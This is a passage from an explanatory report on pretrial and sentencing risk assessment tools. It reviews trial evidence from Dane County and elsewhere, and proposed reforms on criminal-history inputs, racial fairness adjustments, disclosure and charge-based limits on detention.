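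The effect wore off much faster in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. The county introduced risk assessment all at once, so *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) could compare people arrested just before and just after the change. Release without money bail increased by 6.5%, and detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime during release did not increase, though there were some signs that non-violent crime did.

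A federal judge found that local judges in Harris County, Texas, had also departed from pretrial staff's recommendations for release up to 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*.

### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial is the strongest design for measuring a tool's effect. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one in the county from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of first hearings, the court official in charge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer received the PSA's scores and a recommendation based on local policy. In the other half, none of them did. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls it the first real-world trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases.

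The main choice at these hearings was between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment for release. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so people given cash bail must pay the full amount to be released. Some do, and people given a signature bond can still be held if another authority wants them in custody.

A trial like this avoids much of the selective labels problem. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases, and the judge releases 700 people in each.

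| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then re-arrested | 140 | 120 |
| Released, not re-arrested | 560 | 580 |
| Jailed | 300 | 300 |

Some of the jailed people would have stayed out of trouble if released, but nobody knows how many, so the total number of mistakes is unknown. The difference between the two halves can still be estimated. A coin toss decided which cases went into which half, so both should have about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge with the tool released 20 more of these people, and so must have jailed 20 fewer. Together with the 20 fewer re-arrests, this means the tool prevented 40 mistakes per 1,000 cases.

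In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The percentages in this table come from their counts.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommendation was cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

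The judge agreed with the recommendation slightly more often after seeing it, but required cash bail just as often and made mistakes at the same rate. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which reuses data from the trial, notes that the first analysis covered a single judge, so these results may reflect that one person as much as judges in general.

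Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. For missed hearings and for violence, the recommendations alone did significantly worse than the judge, mainly because following them would have led to cash bail for more people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though models have improved a lot since then.

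This appears to contradict the finding that 90% of judges do worse than a tool. Most of the conflict comes from how the two studies account for strictness. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a tool that released the same number of people. In Dane County, the tool was stricter than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases while the judge required it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave equal weight to an unnecessary cash bail and a missed offender in their basic comparison.

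With a rare outcome like violence, that difference in strictness can determine the result by itself. Suppose 5% of people would have a violent arrest if released. A tool that ranked everyone perfectly but recommended cash bail for 36% would still be wrong about 31% of people. A judge who required it for 25% and missed everyone who would have such an arrest would be wrong about only 30%. The violence result is therefore good evidence against following Dane County's recommendations automatically, but weak evidence about whether the PSA ranks people better or worse than the judge does.

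### The trial's final results

In January 2024, after a two-year follow-up, Griffin, Danser and colleagues summarised the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Decisions had moved modestly towards the recommendations. Their clearest example is for people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6.

| Decision for people who scored 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
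|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The PSA made no statistically significant difference to what happened after these decisions. Police re-arrested 28% of people in the half with the PSA and 27% in the half without it. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

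That conclusion is a little too strong for violence, because violent arrests are rare and a trial has to be very large to detect a change in them. For example, with 2,000 cases in each group and a violent arrest rate of 5%, chance alone would often produce a difference of one percentage point, which is a fifth of the rate. The trial's results make a large effect on violence unlikely, but the trial could have missed a modest increase or decrease.

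Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both as best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. People with the highest scores were only slightly more likely to miss court than people with the lowest, and the results for new arrests and violence were similar. But this check includes only people who spent at least one day out of jail, so selective labels could make the tool look less accurate than it is.

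The other explanation is that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail made little difference to what people did. Griffin and colleagues estimate that this choice determines whether someone gets into trouble for only about 5% of people. Among people who scored 5, the tool changed about 13 decisions in 100. If the people affected were typical, 5% of those 13 decisions would alter an outcome, which is less than one case in 100. A trial of this size could not detect an effect that small, and a tool with perfect predictions would have run into the same limit.

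If the second explanation is right, the New York City simulation overstates what courts could gain by giving judges a better tool, because it assumes that a decision to jail someone takes effect and prevents the misconduct. Dane County's decisions were mostly about money, and the number of days people spent in jail did not change. The Access to Justice Lab has been pursuing PSA trials elsewhere, and planned to check whether the same two explanations hold there before reporting the combined results.

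## Ways to change, limit or drop criminal-history inputs

Critics of how pretrial tools use criminal records disagree about the remedy. Some would change what the tools count or predict, others would limit what judges can do with the results, and many civil rights groups want courts to stop using the tools. Few of these ideas have been tested in working courts, so most of the evidence comes from applying new formulas to past cases.

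### Convictions in place of arrests

Pennsylvania offers the best precedent for removing arrests from a risk assessment tool, although its tool is for sentencing, not bail. A 2010 law required the state's Commission on Sentencing to build the tool. According to Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the Commission rejected prior arrests as an input in early 2018 because their predictive value differed so much by race. It used convictions instead and accepted a less accurate model.

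That left arrests in the label, because the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) still defined re-offending as a new arrest, or a return to prison for breaking release conditions, within three years. The Commission later changed this too, after complaints about due process and racial disparity in arrest data, according to The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*. Under the final rule in the Pennsylvania Code, a re-arrest counts only if it ends in a conviction. The Commission approved the tool by seven votes to two in September 2019, according to the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019), and it took effect in July 2020.

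Using convictions instead of arrests, both as inputs and as the outcome being predicted, removes many weak accusations, but "conviction" can be defined broadly. The 2018 proposal counted people as convicted if they were accepted into certain diversion programmes, which let defendants meet conditions instead of going to trial.

Racial gaps also remain when scores use convictions instead of arrests. In *Prior Record Score, Disparate Impact, & Recidivism in Pennsylvania*, Chen, Gunathilake and colleagues (2022) studied the separate record score in the state's sentencing guidelines, which uses convictions and juvenile findings of guilt. Among the 785,952 people in their data, black people had higher scores on average even though they were younger and had had less time to collect convictions. In New York City, Picard and colleagues built a test tool that left out prior arrests and counted convictions,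 sentences, missed court dates, open cases and probation. Among people with no new arrest within two years, it rated 23% of black defendants high risk, compared with 17% of Hispanic and 10% of white defendants.

Removing arrests is still a reasonable change. RAND's *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* recommends using convictions rather than arrests in models for criminal background checks. But after Pennsylvania made this change, the AI Now Institute (2019) opposed the revised tool, repeating its objections that such tools perpetuate racial bias and fail to reduce incarceration. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study, found that judges mostly ignored the tool.

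### Old and minor entries

Most of the PSA's criminal-history items have no time limit. A 50-year-old whose only record is a felony conviction and prison sentence from age 25 gets three points on the new-arrest scale, which convert to a score of 3 out of 6. If the PSA looked back only ten years, he would score 1.

DeMichele, Inkpen and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough*, varied the look-back period for the new-arrest scale from one year to ten, using jail admissions from a large jurisdiction in the south-eastern United States. They found that shorter periods could put fewer people in the high-risk range with no loss of predictive validity. The drop in high-risk scores is partly automatic, since removing points can only lower scores. But the lack of any loss in validity suggests that the old entries were adding very little. The study measured validity by re-arrest, so it can't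 show whether the shorter record is a fairer guide to crime.

A time limit on criminal history would exclude some serious old entries. A five-year limit would probably have excluded the armed robbery conviction of Decarlos Brown, the man charged in the Charlotte killing, whose PSA score was arguably already too low. The limit would also need to run from the date of release, because otherwise someone who had just served eight years in prison would appear to have a clean recent record.

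Some evidence supports dropping misdemeanour convictions. Mayson reports that the statistician Richard Berk and Marie VanNostrand, a co-developer of the PSA, each found that past misdemeanour convictions were less predictive of a serious arrest for people of color than for white people. VanNostrand told Mayson that she looks for factors that predict equally well for each race and discards the rest. The PSA nevertheless adds a point for a misdemeanour conviction.

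New York City's revised release assessment, which considers only recent convictions, is the largest working example. Peterson explains that the city's Criminal Justice Agency replaced its 2003 version in November 2019 partly to make use of newer data. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, describes the research behind the new version. The next table, from the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025), a research centre at John Jay College, shows how often the tool recommended release without conditions from 2021 to 2023 and how often judges ordered it.

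| Charge | Tool recommended it | Judges ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 42% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |

The tool's lenience can't be attributed to the shorter look-back alone, because the agency changed the items, the weights and the recommendation matrix together, and the tool predicts only court attendance, which is usually high. The table does show that a more lenient formula achieves little when judges are free to disregard it.

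### Predicting only violence

Mayson's first choice is for tools to predict arrest for violent crime instead of any arrest. She argues that a tool should predict something closer to the harm that courts want to avoid.

In 2018, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing proposed a scale to predict re-arrest for crimes against a person, including simple assault. About 11% of people in the data had such a re-arrest, compared with fewer than 4% of those the scale rated low risk. But too many of the people rated high risk had no such re-arrest, so the Commission decided not to report the scale's high-risk results. The Commission's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (July 2019) removed the scale. By then the Commission put the rate at just under 5%, probably because it now counted only arrests that led to convictions. If so, two sensible reforms worked against each other, because a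 stricter definition of re-offending lowers the recorded rate of violence and makes a high-risk rating less likely to be correct.

Mayson praised the Commission for admitting that it could not predict violence well enough to give judges the scores. She also argued that officials who cannot predict an event well enough should not fall back on one that is easier to predict. The Commission did fall back in this way, by keeping its scale for re-offending of any kind.

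A tool that predicts a narrower outcome may work better for particular kinds of violence. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing has twice recommended a separate tool, the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment, for bail decisions in domestic violence cases. The state would have to amend its law before the Commission could help courts adopt the tool.

### Removing racial information from the inputs

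Leaving race out of a formula does not make its predictions the same for each race, because the other inputs differ by race. Johndrow and Lum (2017) showed this in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, using criminal histories recorded at sentencing, and proposed altering the inputs until nobody could infer race from them.

With prior arrests, for instance, the program ranks people by their count within their own group, then replaces each person's count with that of the person at the same rank in a comparison group. In this invented example, the last column is the count the tool would use for someone in the more heavily policed group.

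| Prior arrests | Share of less policed group | Share of more policed group | Adjusted count, more policed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 10% | 3 |

After the adjustment, 40% of each group have a count of 0, 30% have 1, 20% have 2 and 10% have 3, so the count no longer carries any information about group membership. Real shares rarely match up this exactly, so the program has to give different adjusted counts to some people with identical records, chosen at random. It must also adjust the other inputs in combination, because arrests and age together could still reveal race when neither does alone.

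An earlier paper on the method, *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (2016), reports that its predictions of re-offending were independent of the protected characteristic, with minimal loss of accuracy, and were about as accurate as those of commercial tools.

Richard Berk, Arun Kuchibhotla and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen later used optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total change. They trained a model only on white defendants, then shifted black defendants' whole set of inputs to match the white distribution, so that the model would treat black defendants as if they were white. They reported large gains in fairness in a sample of 300,000 people at their first court appearance. The shift doesn't change forecasts for white defendants, which may make it more politically acceptable.

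Both methods remove the entire difference between the groups' records. This would make the counts more accurate if the extra arrests in the table all came from heavier policing, but would hide a real difference in crime if they all came from more offending. Like any single adjustment for race, it would probably make drug arrest counts more accurate and robbery counts less accurate. The deduction is also the same for everyone of a given race and record, so a black man from a quiet suburb gets it even if police there rarely arrest anyone.

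When recorded re-arrest rates differ by race, making a model predict re-arrest equally often for each race can also cause it to miss many people who are re-arrested. Mayson describes a study in which Berk forecast re-arrest for young people. The original model wrongly predicted re-arrest for 28% of the black youths who were not re-arrested and 16% of the white youths who were not. When Berk made it predict re-arrest equally often for both races, those rates fell to 4% and 9%, but the model then missed 50% of the black youths who were re-arrested and 40% of the white ones. Mayson argues that black communities may also suffer most of the harm from the crimes the model misses.

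### Using race openly

Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, writes that police there arrested black men so often for trivial things that one could learn almost nothing about a black man from three past arrests, while the same number was a bad sign in a white man. In her example, letting the weight of an arrest vary by race would make the tool both fairer and more accurate.

The correction depends on a sound label, and the re-arrests that Ellis and Frank used were not one. The correction can even work against black defendants when the label is re-arrest. In Picard and colleagues' New York data, police re-arrested 39% of the black defendants rated moderate risk, compared with 26% of the white defendants with the same rating. A developer who added race to that model would raise black defendants' estimated risk.

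The law is a bigger obstacle, because courts require a government that treats people differently by race to show a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored method. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina under that test. Picard and colleagues think race-specific formulas or cut-offs would be "a cure worse than the disease", and ask how a court would decide which race a defendant belongs to. Johndrow and Lum's adjustment and the optimal transport method face the same difficulty, because both use a person's race to alter the inputs.

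Pennsylvania kept sex in its formula for a similar reason. In its data, 35% of men and 26% of women re-offended. Removing sex would have raised the share of women rated high risk from 7.9% to 14%, with more of them wrongly rated. It would have changed nothing for men. Courts review distinctions by sex less strictly than those by race, so the precedent may not apply to race.

### Rules based on age and missed court dates

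A more drastic option is to drop most of the record. Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and colleagues showed that a checklist with two items, age and the number of earlier missed court dates, predicted missed court about as well as a machine-learning model that used every available fact. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that age and the number of prior convictions predicted re-arrest in ProPublica's data about as well as COMPAS did. So a court could drop most of the disputed inputs with very little loss of accuracy, and a defence lawyer could check the score in seconds.

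A tool that uses less criminal history has to rely more on other facts, which tends to mean age. Even in Picard and colleagues' test tool, which uses many facts, an 18-year-old man with no record gets 16 of the 43 points for his age and sex. A misdemeanour property charge, such as shoplifting, adds one more point and puts him in the second-highest of five risk categories. Few people would accept jailing a first-time shoplifter because of his age, which he did not choose.

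Missed court dates are not a neutral measure either, because they depend on whether a court sends reminders and how it treats people who were in hospital. They are also a more natural guide to future attendance than to violence, so the short checklist is a good candidate for deciding who needs a text reminder or a lift to court, but not for deciding who is dangerous.

### Testing, disclosure and limits on use

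California regulates the tools instead of redesigning them. Senate Bill 36, passed in 2019, requires pretrial agencies that use a tool to validate it at least every three years. The validation must cover accuracy and any disparate effect by sex, race or ethnicity. Agencies must publish the items and their weights, and the state's Judicial Council must report on outcomes and possible bias. Nguyen and colleagues cite this law as an example of state policy that addresses fairness between groups but neglects the idea that similar individuals should get similar treatment.

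Disclosure lets outsiders find problems, as they did in San Francisco's 2021 validation. But the law sets no minimum standard for the results, so a county can publish a study showing that its violence flag barely works and keep using it. The required studies also usually measure re-offending by arrest, so a tool can do well in them despite label bias.

Another proposal is to print the error rate next to the flag. In Bernalillo County, a report could show that about 9 of every 100 people with the flag had a violent re-arrest and 91 did not, compared with 4 of every 100 people without it. Those figures are much harder to misread than "high risk for violence". Wisconsin already requires a similar disclosure at sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), its Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores only alongside a written warning about their limits, including the concern that they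 may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants.

Someone still has to choose which error rate to publish. Students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed Pennsylvania's tool using error rates calculated by dividing people into two halves by score.

| | Did not re-offend | Re-offended |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low risk | 19,431 | 3,507 |
| Rated high risk | 10,967 | 11,947 |

The students pointed out that 48% of the people rated high risk did not re-offend. The Commission answered that the tool had correctly rated as high risk 77% of the people who did re-offend, and said this disproved the "myth" that it was no better than a coin flip. Both figures are correct, and the tool does beat a coin flip, but a judge looking at a high-risk rating needs the students' figure, which measures how often people with that rating do not re-offend.

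Pennsylvania had planned to show judges the risk score, its inputs and its accuracy, but decided in 2019 to hide all three. The state bar association had urged the Commission to reject the tool, and suggested that judges did not need to see a score to get better information. The form now recommends a fuller report on the person's risks and needs when the score is unusually high or low, without indicating which. This protects defendants from the label, but it makes the rating harder to challenge and gives judges less reason to care about it. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) describes the deep public scepticism that the tool attracted during a decade of development, despite repeated hearings.

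A rule against detaining anyone on a flag alone is easy to adopt and defend. *Loomis* has a similar rule for sentencing, and under Pennsylvania's 2018 proposal, neither the score nor the risk category alone should guide the sentence. But a judge can satisfy such a rule by naming one other fact. With the PSA's violence flag, that fact will often be the current violent charge, which has already contributed two of the four points needed to raise the flag. A stronger rule would require evidence the formula has not already counted, such as a threat against a witness.

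### Limiting detention by charge

Legislators can also limit detention to certain charges, so that a high score has no effect in other cases. Picard and colleagues simulated such a rule on New York City's 2015 arrests.

| Who is detained | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whom judges actually detained | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Everyone in the highest of five risk categories | 22% | 16% | 10% |
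| People in the top two risk categories who also face a violent felony or domestic violence charge | 13% | 14% | 13% |

The combined rule halves detention and nearly removes the racial gap without changing the formula. This is the most encouraging result of these proposals, but the numbers need checking. About 19% of defendants faced one of the listed charges, and about 31% were in the top two risk categories. For 13% to meet both conditions, two-thirds of the people with those charges would have to be in the top two categories, even though the tool gives no points for violent charges. If charge and risk category were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 6%. A stricter version, limited to the highest category, would detain only 3.1% of people. Its false positive rate is 2.4% for black defendants and 0.4% for white defendants, a gap of only two percentage points but a ratio of six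 to one.

In January 2020, New York State began limiting bail by charge, barring judges from setting money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. The Data Collaborative for Justice (2022) lists the aims as less detention, fewer poor people held on bail and smaller racial disparities. Legislators restored judges' discretion for some charges that April, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Assessing the Potential Impact of 2020 Bail Reforms*. John Jay College reports that judges set bail or ordered detention less often in 2020 than in 2019, and about as often in 2021 as in 2020. The pandemic began within weeks of the law taking effect, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the reform caused.

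Limits based on the charge make the charge more important, so inflated booking charges like those in San Francisco would do more harm. A law that sets such limits should therefore use the charge a prosecutor has reviewed, though that charge is still an unproven accusation.

### Calls to abandon the tools

In 2018 more than a hundred civil rights organisations signed a statement that began, as Mayson quotes it, "We believe that jurisdictions should not use risk assessment instruments in pretrial decisionmaking." They also set conditions for places that would use the tools anyway, including that a tool should never recommend detention and that nobody should be detained without an individual hearing where a lawyer can contest the evidence. The signers wanted courts to release most people and stop using money bail.

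The Pretrial Justice Institute, once a leading advocate of pretrial risk assessment tools, reversed its position in February 2020. It concluded that the tools could no longer be part of the solution, however carefully developers built them, because the data behind them reflect structural racism and using those data deepens the inequity. This objection applies to the tools whatever inputs or weights they use.

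Mayson agrees with much of the diagnosis but rejects the conclusion. She argues that all prediction reflects the past. If police arrested black people more often in the past, any competent forecast of arrest will predict more arrests for black people in future, whether it comes from a judge reading a rap sheet or a formula counting its entries. Abandoning the formula leaves the judge's forecast in place, which is harder to inspect and may add the judge's own prejudices.

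She would therefore change what courts predict and how they respond to the prediction. In her view, courts can use data on serious crime if those data are reliable. Otherwise, the state has no basis for restraining people on a forecast, whoever makes it. A high score should normally lead to help, such as treatment, housing or transport to court, and courts should detain only the few people who pose an acute threat. A wrong high-risk label would then do much less damage. She also suggests paying for faster trials, which would leave less time for anyone to miss court or be arrested again.

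Mayson's test for whether data are reliable is hard to apply. In Mecklenburg County, MDRC found that black defendants were more likely than others to be rated high risk, and said it was impossible to know how far this reflected real risk and how far biased records. Mayson accepts that in some cases nobody can separate the two. Taken seriously, her argument might rule out far more predictions than it permits.

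Critics have a good answer to the claim that judges are worse than tools. Like the signers of the 2019 letter, they want detention to be rare, not a return to the old system, so the fair comparison is between a tool and release. Courts also usually add a tool to a judge's own prediction instead of replacing it, and Mayson concedes that the combination could compound the bias of both. On offering help instead of restraint, she describes a policing programme that was meant to give likely offenders social support as well as threaten them with punishment, but in practice the support tended to disappear. Critics can reasonably expect the same to happen in a court that has a jail and very few social workers.

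Still, their answer works only where courts stop detaining people as dangerous in practice. Under New York's bail law, judges have long been supposed to consider court attendance, not danger. Yet judges in New York City released people charged with violent felonies without conditions far less often than recommended by a tool built to predict attendance. A serious charge can give someone a reason to flee, which may explain part of the difference. Some judges are probably also predicting violence, without a formula that anyone can check.
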